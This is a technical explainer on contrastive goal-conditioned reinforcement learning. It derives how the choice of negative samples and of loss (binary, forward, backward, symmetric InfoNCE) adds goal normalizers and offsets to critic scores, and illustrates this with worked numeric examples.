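# How negative sampling shapes contrastive similarity rewards for goal-reaching agents

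## Goals, stored experience and similarity scores learned by contrast

Contrastive reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a simulated robot arm or a four-legged robot in a maze, to bring about any situation a user names as its goal. The agent learns from a record of its own behaviour. A neural network scores each combination of a situation, an action and a goal. Training raises the score when the goal is an outcome that followed the action, and lowers it when the goal was drawn from elsewhere in the record. Researchers use the scores to pick actions, to reward other learning algorithms and to compare goals. At its theoretical optimum, the score equals the log-probability of reaching the goal minus the log-frequency with which training used that goal as an unrelated example, so it doesn't measure reachability alone.

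### An agent that takes its goal as an input

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a new state and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Training aims for a high sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected value of that sum when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on.

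An ordinary agent has one reward function and therefore one task. A goal-conditioned agent has a policy $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ that also takes a goal $g$ as input. In most of this literature, the goal is another state, such as a block at a particular spot on a table or a robot in a particular corner of a maze. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea back at least to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work on grid worlds with few enough states to enumerate.

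A reward given only when the agent reaches its goal matches the task exactly, but an agent that never gets there learns nothing. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give a toy example in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. The state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target. For more than about 40 bits, a standard algorithm will in practice never receive any reward other than −1. Better exploration does not help, because there are too many strings. An engineer can write a smoother reward by hand, for instance one based on the distance to the target, but that takes knowledge of each task, and a distance that ignores walls can mislead an agent in a maze.

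### The replay buffer and relabelling

Most of these agents keep a replay buffer, a large store of past experience from which training draws random samples. Most later contrastive methods build on *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which used a buffer of 1,000,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next) and batches of 256. The buffer stored whole trajectories rather than separate transitions, so that training could look up what came after any recorded moment.

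Relabelling uses that record by replacing the goal the agent was pursuing with a state it reached later in the episode. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player who shoots at a net and misses to the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can learn from it as a success at a different task. On the bit-flipping problem, this change alone raised the largest size a standard Q-learning agent could solve from 13 bits to 50.

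Relabelling stored experience with a new goal is valid because the goal influences only the agent's choices. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that the commanded goal does not affect the environment's dynamics, so the recorded transitions remain accurate under any goal. The actions, however, came from a policy pursuing the original goal $g$, and the agent might have chosen differently for the new goal $g'$.

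Relabelling also carries over any imbalance in the buffer, where some states appear often and others hardly at all. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, on a task where a robot arm must push a puck to a target. Early in training the arm moves at random and seldom touches the puck, so the puck's final position is often its starting position. Relabelling then produces many examples labelled as successes in which the arm never moved the puck.

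### The discounted occupancy

The usual way to choose a later state to learn from is to draw a random delay $k$ from a geometric distribution and take the agent's state exactly $k$ steps later. A delay of $k$ steps has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Eysenbach and colleagues used, the average delay is 100 steps and half of all draws are 69 steps or fewer.

The discounted occupancy $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability that this procedure lands on $g$ when it starts from state $s$ and action $a$ at time $t$. It adds up, over all delays, the chance of drawing the delay times the chance of being at $g$ after it:

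$$p(g \mid s,a) = \sum_{k \ge 1} \left[(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}\right] P(s_{t+k}=g \mid s,a).$$

This value is high when the agent reaches the goal soon and stays there, so "the probability of reaching the goal", as many authors describe it, is loose. If an agent is certain to arrive at $g$ after ten steps, the occupancy is $0.99^9$, about 0.91, if it then stays for good, but only about 0.009 if it passes through once and never returns. In a continuous world the chance of hitting any exact point is zero, so $p(g \mid s,a)$ becomes a density, which can exceed 1 and whose size depends on the units of measurement. Some papers use other names for the occupancy, such as *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), which calls it the successor measure.

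The occupancy matters because it is itself a Q-function. Eysenbach and colleagues define the reward for goal $g$ as the probability of being at the goal at the next step, scaled by a constant:

$$r_g(s_t,a_t) = (1-\gamma)\,p(s_{t+1}=g \mid s_t,a_t).$$

Their Proposition 1 states that the Q-function for this reward equals the discounted occupancy of $g$. The Q-function sums the expected rewards, giving weight $\gamma^{k-1}$ to the reward for arriving at step $k$. That reward is $(1-\gamma)$ times the probability of moving onto $g$ from the agent's state after $k-1$ steps. Averaging over the possible states at that point gives $(1-\gamma)$ times the probability of being at $g$ after $k$ steps. Each term of the Q-function is therefore $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}P(s_{t+k}=g \mid s,a)$, and these terms sum to the occupancy.

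The formula above starts the occupancy sum at the next step, so the two sides match without any adjustment to the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues instead start the sum at the present step and add a correction to the first reward, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues put an extra factor of $\gamma$ into the reward.

Nobody has to write a distance function or label successes, and any technique for estimating probabilities can be used to estimate values. However, a buffer holds trajectories from many commanded goals and many past versions of the policy, so it can only be used to estimate occupancy under that mixture of behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues state explicitly that their method learns this average. If most trajectories in the buffer cross a hallway, the hallway has a high occupancy because agents pass through it on the way to other places, whether or not an agent told to stop there could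 do so.

### Two encoders and a contrast

Contrastive methods estimate the occupancy indirectly, through a similarity between two lists of numbers. One neural network, the encoder $\phi$, turns a state-action pair into such a list, its embedding. A second encoder $\psi$ does the same for a goal. In the experiments of Eysenbach and colleagues each list has 64 entries. The critic score is their inner product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

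$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g).$$

The inner product of two embeddings can take any value, positive or negative. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared it with cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the embeddings, and with negative distances between them. Cosine similarity did clearly worse, and the best of the others depended on the task.

Training needs positive and negative examples, both defined relative to a state-action pair $(s,a)$ called the anchor. A positive is a goal that followed the anchor, sampled by the geometric draw described above. A negative is a goal drawn without regard to the anchor. In the standard recipe, it is a future state of another, randomly chosen state-action pair. A goal is called negative only because of how it was sampled, so it can still be reachable from the anchor and may well be a state the agent would have visited next.

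One batch supplies both positive and negative pairs with almost no extra computation. Scoring 256 anchors, each with its own positive goal, against all 256 goals gives a table with 256 rows and 256 columns. The 256 diagonal entries pair each anchor with the goal that followed it. The other 65,280 entries pair anchors with one another's goals and serve as negatives.

A contrastive loss is a penalty that shrinks as the diagonal of this table stands out more. The binary version classifies each entry separately by whether the goal came from the anchor's future, with high scores counting as yes and low scores as no. The other common version, InfoNCE, treats each row as a multiple-choice question in which the right goal for an anchor has to outscore the other goals. InfoNCE can also be applied to the columns, where the right anchor for a goal has to outscore the other anchors, or to both rows and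 columns by adding the two penalties.

The network learns its scores only by contrasting positives with negatives, without targets such as "this goal has probability 0.2". A different supply of negatives can therefore give the same goal a different score, even when the environment and the agent's behaviour have not changed.

### Value, reward or yardstick

Once trained, the critic outputs a score for any pair of anchor and goal, and people use that score for purposes that require it to have quite different properties.

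Eysenbach and colleagues use the similarity score as a value function. They fix the state and the goal and train the policy to choose actions with high scores. The score already accounts for future outcomes, so no further reinforcement learning is necessary. In this sense, relabelling becomes a complete learning algorithm rather than an add-on. In a variant without policy training, a generator proposes several actions and the agent executes the one with the highest score. Both versions compare scores for a single goal (a within-goal comparison), and only the order of those scores matters.

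The score can also serve as a reward that a separate algorithm adds up over time. In an early version, Warde-Farley and colleagues trained an embedding to pick out an episode's goal from a set of "decoy" goals. They then rewarded a Q-learning agent at the end of the episode with the cosine similarity between its final state and the goal, setting negative values to zero. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead reward the agent at every step, and for low similarity. For each state-action pair, they sample a state from later in the trajectory and give a higher reward when the similarity is lower, which draws the agent towards places with unpredictable futures. They use this reward with PPO and SAC, two general-purpose algorithms. Because the algorithm adds the scores up, their size matters as well as their rank. The sampled future state also changes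 from step to step, so the total mixes scores for different goals.

The score is also used to choose among goals or to decide whether the agent has achieved one. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) uses contrastive representations both to train a policy and to select waypoints, which are intermediate goals on the way to a distant one. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) infers a demonstrator's goal from a single demonstration, and argues that this inference goes wrong unless it accounts for how hard the candidate goals are to reach relative to one another. Both tasks involve comparing goals. Declaring success is harder because it needs a threshold that means the same thing for every goal. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026), which scores a robot's final state by its closeness to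 embeddings of earlier successes, warns that the result "is not a calibrated probability of success", even though it always lies between 0 and 1. That score comes from distances rather than a contrastive inner product, but the same warning applies to contrastive scores.

In *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, Singh (2026) separates three easily confused uses of a contrastive critic's scores: picking the right goal for a fixed anchor, ranking actions for a fixed state and goal, and comparing scores across unrelated situations. Singh points out that the usual tests measure only how well the critic picks the right goal. A critic can do this very well and still rank actions badly.

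The score is easily mistaken for a probability because the literature often describes it as one. In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a large robot model whose goals are written instructions. Their abstract presents the inner product as an approximation to the logarithm of the discounted occupancy, and therefore as a measure of whether an instruction is physically feasible from the robot's current state. Under that interpretation, scores for different instructions should be directly comparable.

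For a robot in a given state and about to make a given movement, a trained critic gives a score of 3 to "block in the left bin" and 1 to "block on the top shelf". If the scores were log-probabilities, the gap of 2 would make the bin $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the shelf. They are not log-probabilities, so the bin may not be easier to reach, even though training compared goals for a fixed anchor.

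## How the sampling of negatives becomes a term in the score

The gap of 2 between the scores for the bin and the shelf has an exact meaning, but working it out requires knowing how often training drew each goal as a negative. The meaning also depends on the loss, because the binary loss fully determines every score, while each version of InfoNCE leaves part of the score undetermined.

Suppose training takes anchors $(s,a)$ from the replay buffer, positives from the discounted occupancy $p(g \mid s,a)$, and negatives from some distribution $q(g)$ that does not depend on the anchor. Suppose also that data is unlimited and the network is flexible enough to give every anchor-goal pair its own score. No real network meets these conditions, so the formulas below describe the target of training, which a trained critic only approximates.

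### The binary loss

The binary loss converts each score into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ and treats the result as the estimated chance that the goal is a positive. With one negative for each positive, training maximises the following sum for each anchor:

$$\sum_g \Big[\, p(g \mid s,a)\,\log \sigma(f) + q(g)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(f)\big) \Big].$$

Each goal contributes its own term, and a flexible network can maximise the terms one at a time. The slope of $\log\sigma(f)$ is $1-\sigma(f)$, and the slope of $\log(1-\sigma(f))$ is $-\sigma(f)$. At the maximum the two pulls balance:

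$$p(g \mid s,a)\,\big(1-\sigma(f)\big) = q(g)\,\sigma(f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma(f^*) = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g \mid s,a)+q(g)}.$$

Of all the times that training pairs $g$ with this anchor, this fraction is the share in which $g$ really followed it. Inverting the logistic function gives the score:

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q(g).$$

The overall slope falls steadily as $f$ rises, so there is only one maximum.

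The goal normalizer, $-\log q(g)$, appears because the classifier has to distinguish positive pairs from negatives, whose goals are drawn from $q(g)$. Seeing a goal paired with an anchor is weaker evidence of a real connection if the same goal is also often paired with other anchors.

In the robot example, suppose the bin made up 0.1% of the negatives and the shelf 2%. Their normalizers are 6.9 and 3.9. Subtracting these from the scores of 3 and 1 gives log-probabilities of −3.9 and −2.9, or occupancies of about 2.0% and 5.4%. The shelf's occupancy is 2.7 times the bin's, even though its score is lower.

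The derivation works for any $q$ that covers every goal the agent can reach. If training never draws some reachable goal as a negative, the loss never penalizes a high score for that goal, and its optimal score is infinite. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) takes its negatives from a separate set of non-expert demonstrations, so its formula for the optimum divides the occupancy by that set's state distribution.

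In the standard recipe of Eysenbach and colleagues, $q(g)$ is the replay marginal $p(g)$, the overall frequency of $g$ among future states in the buffer. Their Lemma 4.1 states the result in terms of the Q-function:

$$\exp\big(f^*(s,a,g)\big) = \frac{1}{p(g)}\,Q_g(s,a).$$

Here $Q_g$ is the value under the mixture of behaviour that filled the buffer. The lemma describes $1/p(g)$ as a multiplicative constant, but it is constant only for a fixed goal.

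Contrastive training avoids fitting a normalised density, but it leaves an unknown factor for each goal. A method that fits the density $p(g \mid s,a)$ directly would not have this factor. Eysenbach and colleagues tried one as a baseline. It did best on a maze task whose goals were two coordinates, but it struggled when goals had many dimensions.

### More negatives lower every score equally

With $k$ negatives for each positive, the second term of the sum counts $k$ times. The balance becomes $p\,(1-\sigma) = k\,q\,\sigma$, and the optimum is

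$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q(g) - \log k.$$

In the 256-by-256 table of Eysenbach and colleagues, each positive comes with 255 negatives, which shifts the score by $-\log 255$, or about −5.5. Lemma 4.1 assumes one negative per positive, so it omits this shift.

The score of a goal unrelated to the anchor confirms the shift. Such a goal is exactly as common after the anchor as among the negatives, so its score is −5.5. The logistic function turns this into 1/256, the share of positives in the table. A score of zero already means that the goal is 255 times as common after the anchor as among the negatives.

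The bin and the shelf would now score −2.5 and −4.5. The gap is still 2, so the shift changes no ranking. But it matters to anyone who sets a fixed threshold for success or compares critics trained with different batch sizes. Eysenbach and colleagues used batches of 1,024 for their experiments on fixed datasets, which moves the shift to −6.9.

Researchers on language knew this formula years earlier. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector by training it to tell the word's real neighbours in a text from randomly drawn words. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that the inner products of these vectors approximate the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a word and its neighbour, shifted by a global constant. PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

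$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y).$$

If $x$ is the anchor and $y$ is the goal, this is the binary optimum when negatives are drawn from the replay marginal, and the global constant is $-\log k$.

Word2vec also shows how $q$ can differ from the marginal. It draws its negatives from the word frequencies raised to the power 3/4, as Ma and Collins (2018) note in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*. Its optimal scores therefore subtract only three quarters of a word's log-frequency (plus a constant), so frequent words score somewhat higher than their PMI.

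Ma and Collins wanted to estimate probabilities rather than PMI. In their version of the binary loss, the classifier receives the score minus $\log q$, and its formula includes the number of negatives. The score therefore estimates the log-probability, up to one constant. Contrastive reinforcement learning gives the classifier only the inner product, so the score includes both the $-\log q$ term and the term for the number of negatives.

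### The forward loss leaves an offset for each anchor

The forward loss applies InfoNCE to each row of the table. A row has one anchor and $B$ candidate goals, which are the positive and $B-1$ negatives drawn from $q$. The network's estimated probability that candidate $i$ is the positive is the softmax of the scores, $e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$.

The correct probability is easy to find. If candidate $i$ is the positive, the chance of seeing this set of candidates is $p(g_i \mid s,a)$ times $q(g_j)$ for all the others. Dividing by the product of all the $q$ values, which is the same whichever candidate is the positive, leaves $p(g_i \mid s,a)/q(g_i)$. The correct probability is therefore

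$$P(i \text{ is the positive}) = \frac{p(g_i \mid s,a)/q(g_i)}{\sum_j p(g_j \mid s,a)/q(g_j)}.$$

The softmax matches it for every possible set of candidates when

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q(g) + c(s,a).$$

The anchor offset $c(s,a)$ can be any function of the anchor, because it scales the softmax's numerator and denominator equally and cancels. The goal normalizer differs between the candidates, so it does not cancel. Ma and Collins proved the corresponding result for any number of negatives, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives the optimum in the same form.

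In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) use this derivation to estimate PMI by prompting a language model to pick the true item from a list. They point out that the resulting probability depends on the other items on the list, so estimates from different lists are not comparable. A trained critic's score for a pair does not depend on the rest of the batch, although the softmax probability computed from it does.

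An undetermined $c(s,a)$ can make an agent prefer the wrong action. Suppose one action has an occupancy of 0.2 for the goal and another has 0.1, which puts the better action ahead by 0.69 on the log scale. If the worse action's offset is higher by 1, the worse action scores higher overall, and this does not increase the forward loss.

Eysenbach and colleagues saw this problem and added a penalty to their InfoNCE variant. For each anchor they compute the log-sum-exp of its scores, which is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, and penalise its square with a weight of 0.01. At the optimum, for $B$ goals drawn from $q$,

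$$\log \sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{f^*(s,a,g_i)} = c(s,a) + \log \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{p(g_i \mid s,a)}{q(g_i)} \approx c(s,a) + \log B.$$

The last step holds because the average of $p/q$ over draws from $q$ equals the sum of $p(g \mid s,a)$ over all goals, which is 1. The penalty therefore pushes $c(s,a)$ towards $-\log B$ for every anchor. The published derivation replaces the sum with an average, which drops the $\log B$ and makes the target zero. With 256 goals, the correct target is −5.5, almost exactly the shift that the binary loss produces.

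The average of 1 does not depend on $q$, so the penalty does not constrain the goal normalizer. The penalty makes different actions comparable but does not change how different goals compare.

The approximation is rough in places, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. The batch contains the positive as well as the negatives, and if an anchor's future is very predictable, the ratio for its positive can exceed 1,000 and outweigh the other 255 goals combined. This pulls that anchor's offset below those of other anchors. Even so, the InfoNCE variant beat the binary version on three of their tasks.

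The freedom in $c(s,a)$ also helps when the network is limited in size. The binary optimum requires $q(g)\,e^{f}$ to have the same sum for every anchor, which such a network may be unable to satisfy. Ma and Collins showed that the binary method can then converge to wrong probabilities. The ranking method, which corresponds to the forward loss, still converges to the right ones if the network can represent them up to an offset.

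Some losses remove the offset. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes that InfoNCE recovers the ratio of the two distributions only up to a multiplicative constant, and modifies the loss so that the critic estimates the ratio exactly. The older NWJ loss, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, also has a unique optimum, equal to the log-ratio plus 1. Both losses keep the goal normalizer, because the ratio $p(g \mid s,a)/q(g)$ has $q(g)$ in its denominator.

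### The backward loss leaves an offset for each goal

The backward loss is InfoNCE applied to the columns, with one goal and several candidate anchors. The negatives are now anchors, drawn from the buffer at their usual frequency $p(s,a)$. By the same reasoning as before, the probability that anchor $i$ is the right one is proportional to

$$\frac{p(s_i,a_i \mid g)}{p(s_i,a_i)} = \frac{p(g \mid s_i,a_i)}{p(g)}.$$

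Every candidate is paired with the same goal, so $p(g)$ is the same for all of them and cancels. The optimum is

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log p(g \mid s,a) + c(g).$$

The goal offset $c(g)$ can take any value, including $-\log p(g)$ or zero. The backward loss compares anchors for one goal at a time, so it doesn't constrain how the scores of different goals relate. Adding 9 to every score for the shelf would raise the shelf's score from 1 to 10, far above the bin's, without changing the loss. The offsets of a trained critic therefore depend on its starting weights, its architecture and the course of training.

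*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), a much-cited paper, contains a mismatch that makes it easy to confuse the two directions. Poole, Ozair and colleagues give the optimum of InfoNCE as $\log p(y \mid x) + c(y)$ and remark that the critic therefore doesn't need to learn the marginal $p(y)$. Their derivation compares several $x$ for one $y$, which is the backward loss if $y$ is the goal. But their printed formula for the loss compares several $y$ for one $x$, and its optimum is $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + c(x)$. Later papers cite the paper for the second form. Anyone who applies the printed optimum to the forward loss will wrongly conclude that the goal normalizer is optional, when the forward loss determines it.

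A free goal offset can be easy to overlook, as in the robot model of Zhang and colleagues, whose goals are written instructions. Their backward loss gives more weight to moments closer to the end of a demonstration. Their Theorem 1 states that the optimal inner product equals the log-occupancy plus $C(l)$, a function of the instruction $l$. A later equation writes this extra term as "const", which is correct for one instruction but not for comparing two.

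Zhang and colleagues' test of the score involves both kinds of comparison. They scored a recording of a robot packing shoes into a box under the correct instruction and under one that named objects absent from the scene. Under the correct instruction, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.57 as the robot finished, with peaks at the main steps. An offset could not produce that rise, because $C(l)$ stays the same throughout. Under the wrong instruction, the score stayed between 0.04 and 0.20. The gap between the two curves is a cross-goal comparison, and a difference in offsets could have widened or narrowed it. With only one recording and one wrong instruction, the test can't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from the offsets.

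### The symmetric loss leaves a constant for each connected part of the data

The symmetric loss adds the forward and backward losses, so its optimum has to satisfy both. Setting the two formulas equal gives

$$c(s,a) = c(g) + \log q(g).$$

The left side does not change with the goal, and the right side does not change with the anchor. Both must therefore equal a single constant $C$, and

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q(g) + C.$$

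When the goals in the batch serve as one another's negatives, $q(g)$ is the replay marginal and the score is PMI plus a constant. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (2023) derives this for image clustering, and *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states it for data of two kinds, such as images and text. For goal-reaching agents, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, give the same optimum, with their constant in the denominator. (Their first formula for the backward loss has a wrong index, which a later version corrects.)

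Myers and colleagues state the result for large batches, but it also holds for small ones, since neither direction's optimum depends on batch size. Batch size does limit the InfoNCE estimate of mutual information, which is the average PMI over all positives. That estimate can never exceed $\log B$, or 5.5 for a batch of 256, although individual scores can.

The argument for a single constant is incomplete because the equation linking $c(s,a)$ to $c(g)$ holds only for pairs in which the goal can follow the anchor. For all other pairs, the occupancy is zero and the optimal score is minus infinity, whatever the offsets are. Suppose a buffer holds data from two unconnected mazes. Within each maze, overlapping pairs link all the anchors and goals, so they share a constant, but no pair links the two mazes. Adding 5 to every score within the second maze leaves both losses at their minimum, so each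 maze can have its own constant.

A real network gives finite scores and similar outputs for similar inputs, so its constants can't vary completely freely, but the theory doesn't determine their values. The same is true in practice for parts of the data that only a few trajectories connect.

This matters for datasets like that of Zhang and colleagues, who train with both directions. Each moment of a demonstration is a positive only for its own task's instruction. Unless different tasks contain identical situations and movements, each instruction forms a separate part of the data, and even the sum of the two losses does not determine $C(l)$ for any instruction.

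The losses therefore differ in which gaps between scores they determine:

| Loss | Optimal score | Gap between two goals for one anchor | Gap between two actions for one state and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, $k$ negatives | $\log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q(g) - \log k$ | Determined, includes the goal normalizers | Determined |
| Forward | $\log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q(g) + c(s,a)$ | Determined, includes the goal normalizers | Open without a penalty on $c(s,a)$ |
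| Backward | $\log p(g \mid s,a) + c(g)$ | Open | Determined |
| Symmetric | $\log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q(g) + C$ | Determined within a connected part, includes the goal normalizers | Determined within a connected part |

### What the formula for the score can hold

A critic computes its scores from two embeddings, and the formula that combines them may or may not have room for an offset.

An inner product can add exactly the goal normalizer to every score for $g$ if one entry of the anchor embedding $\phi(s,a)$ equals 1 for every anchor and the matching entry of the goal embedding $\psi(g)$ equals $-\log q(g)$. This uses one of the 64 entries in the critics of Eysenbach and colleagues. A second entry can hold $c(s,a)$ in the anchor embedding and 1 in the goal embedding. Some language models include these terms explicitly. Ma and Collins describe one from 2012 that added a learned number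 for each word to the inner product and subtracted another for each preceding text. Its developers found that it still worked well with all the numbers for preceding texts set to zero.

The constant part can lie along any direction in which all anchor embeddings have the same component. A goal with a large normalizer then tends to have a longer embedding, so the length of $\psi(g)$ can reflect how rarely $g$ was sampled as a negative during training. Scaling up a goal embedding instead multiplies its scores, which raises positive ones and lowers negative ones. This resembles an offset only when all anchors have similar scores for the goal.

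Cosine similarity normalizes both embeddings to length 1, so the score stays between −1 and 1. With 255 negatives, the optimal score for an unrelated goal under the binary loss is −5.5, which a plain cosine can't reach. With the forward loss, $c(s,a)$ can shift the whole range, but the scores of two goals can still differ by at most 2, so a plain cosine can't represent ratios $p(g \mid s,a)/q(g)$ that differ by more than a factor of 7.4.

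Many systems divide the cosine by a small number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, scores run from −10 to 10. This range is wide enough to include an offset, but a larger offset leaves less of the range for the part of the score that distinguishes one anchor from another. For example, if both embeddings have a component of 0.6 in the constant direction, the offset is 3.6 and the distinguishing part can vary only between −6.4 and 6.4.

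Eysenbach and colleagues found that normalising the embeddings hurt performance, as did a learned temperature. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also got poor results from cosine similarity. Part of the reason may be that normalised embeddings leave no room for offsets. But a narrow range of scores would hurt performance even if every goal had the same normalizer, and neither comparison separates the two effects. Zhang and colleagues, however, report strong results on robots using normalised embeddings with a learned temperature.

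A negative distance has a different limitation, since it cannot exceed zero. The binary optimum with one negative is positive whenever a goal is more common after the anchor than among the negatives, as is usual for a true positive. Under forward and symmetric losses, the network can avoid this problem by lowering all scores equally, but the differences between goals remain a problem. The network can push a common goal away from all anchors by giving it an extra coordinate that the anchors lack. With an extra coordinate of 3, an anchor at distance 0 moves to distance 3, while an anchor at distance 4 moves only to distance 5. The first score falls by 3 and the second by 1, so the extra coordinate does not act as a constant offset. Squared distances avoid this distortion because the extra coordinate lowers both scores by 9.

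Myers and colleagues use a quasimetric, a distance that may differ between the way there and the way back. Any such distance is zero from a goal to itself, so a score equal to the negative distance would be zero there for every goal, with no room for a normalizer. They therefore add a learned function of the goal to the score. With $p(g \mid g)$ for the occupancy of $g$ when the agent starts there, the optimum splits into two parts:

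$$f^*(s,a,g) = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g \mid g)}}_{-d(s,a,g)} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(g \mid g)}{C\,p(g)}}_{c(g)}.$$

The paper has a minus sign between the two parts, but they sum to the optimum only with a plus sign. The goal normalizer $-\log p(g)$ is entirely in $c(g)$, so the distance does not contain it.

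## What each choice of negatives subtracts

The goal normalizer depends on where the negatives come from. Engineers can take them from the rest of the batch, anywhere in the buffer, the goals they command the agent to reach, or the anchor's own trajectory. Each source has its own $q(g)$, so two critics trained on the same experience but with different negatives can rank the same goals in opposite orders.

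In a small example, an agent moves around a building with three possible goals: a hallway, a side room and a vault. The hallway accounts for 90% of future states in the buffer, the side room for 9% and the vault for 1%. The buffer has two kinds of anchor. Anchor A makes up 20% of the data and reaches the hallway, side room and vault with occupancies of 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. Anchor B makes up the other 80%, with occupancies of 0.905, 0.0875 and 0.0075. The scores below are optima of the binary loss with one negative per positive, so a score of 0 means that the goal is as common after the anchor as among the negatives.

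### Negatives from the rest of the batch

The standard recipe uses other anchors' positives as negatives, so $q(g)$ is the replay marginal and the score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of anchor and goal. Bortkiewicz and colleagues contrast each positive with the rest of its batch, and Singh trained critics with 1,023 such negatives per anchor. The replay marginal still reflects where the policies that filled the buffer went, although Zhang and colleagues describe a negative as a random state unrelated to the current policy.

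Anchor A scores −0.02 for the hallway, 0.11 for the side room and 0.69 for the vault. The vault scores highest because A reaches it twice as often as the average anchor does, even though it makes up only 2% of A's future.

Batch size changes the number of negatives but not their distribution. In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) point out that the number of positives grows linearly with batch size, while the number of negatives grows quadratically. At their recommended batch size of 2,048, a batch has 2,048 positives and about 4.2 million negatives. Eysenbach and colleagues tried scaling the binary loss so that positives and negatives had the same total weight. With batches of 256, this scaling removes the shift of −5.5 from every optimal score, but they found that it had no effect.

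Some in-batch negatives are the same place as the anchor's own positive. When A's positive is the hallway, about 90% of its negatives are hallways too. Removing them looks like a harmless clean-up, but it changes the optimum. Each goal then serves as a negative only when it isn't the positive, which happens with probability $1-p(g \mid s,a)$, and the score becomes

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log p(g \mid s,a) - \log p(g) - \log\big(1-p(g \mid s,a)\big).$$

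A's score for the hallway rises from −0.02 to 2.10 and its score for the vault from 0.69 to 0.71, so the hallway now ranks first. For a fixed goal, the new score still increases with the occupancy, so the actions keep the same order.

Reweighting the positives doesn't automatically change the negatives either. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains robots in settings where a fall or a collision ends the episode. It multiplies each anchor's row of the loss by the share of the anchor's discounted future that comes before the failure, but leaves the negatives unweighted. Suppose half of all anchors are on a ledge, with only 10% of their discounted future coming before a fall. They reach no goal except the ledge itself, which no other anchor reaches. The ledge then makes up 9% of the weighted positives but 50% of the negatives. Its score subtracts $\log 0.5$ instead of about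 $\log 0.09$, so it is not exactly the PMI of the weighted data.

### Goals drawn evenly from the goal space

Suppose training instead draws each of the three goals as a negative with probability 1/3. The normalizer is now the same for every goal, and the score is the log-occupancy plus a constant:

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log p(g \mid s,a) + \log 3.$$

| Goal | A, replay negatives | B, replay negatives | A, uniform negatives | B, uniform negatives |
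|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Side room | 0.11 | −0.03 | −1.20 | −1.34 |
| Vault | 0.69 | −0.29 | −2.81 | −3.79 |

Changing the kind of negative reverses the order of the goals for anchor A. It doesn't change the order of the anchors for any goal, because both anchors' scores for a goal contain the same normalizer. For the vault, A scores 0.98 higher than B with either kind of negative.

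Counting how often each goal appears explains the reversal. Take a batch of 1,000 pairs whose goals are 900 hallways, 90 side rooms and 10 vaults. Each goal has its own column in the table of scores, with one positive entry and 999 negative ones. The 10 vaults therefore have 10 positives and 9,990 negatives, while the 900 hallways have 900 positives and 899,100 negatives. Because both have 999 negatives per positive, a classifier that received the goal but not the anchor could do no better than give every goal the same score.

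Replacing the in-batch negatives with 999 uniform draws per anchor gives each goal about 333,000 negatives, however many positives it has. The hallway then has 370 negatives per positive, the side room 3,700 and the vault 33,300. A classifier given only the goal would now do better by scoring the hallway high and the vault low. Uniform sampling therefore leaves a goal's overall frequency in the score, which in-batch sampling removes.

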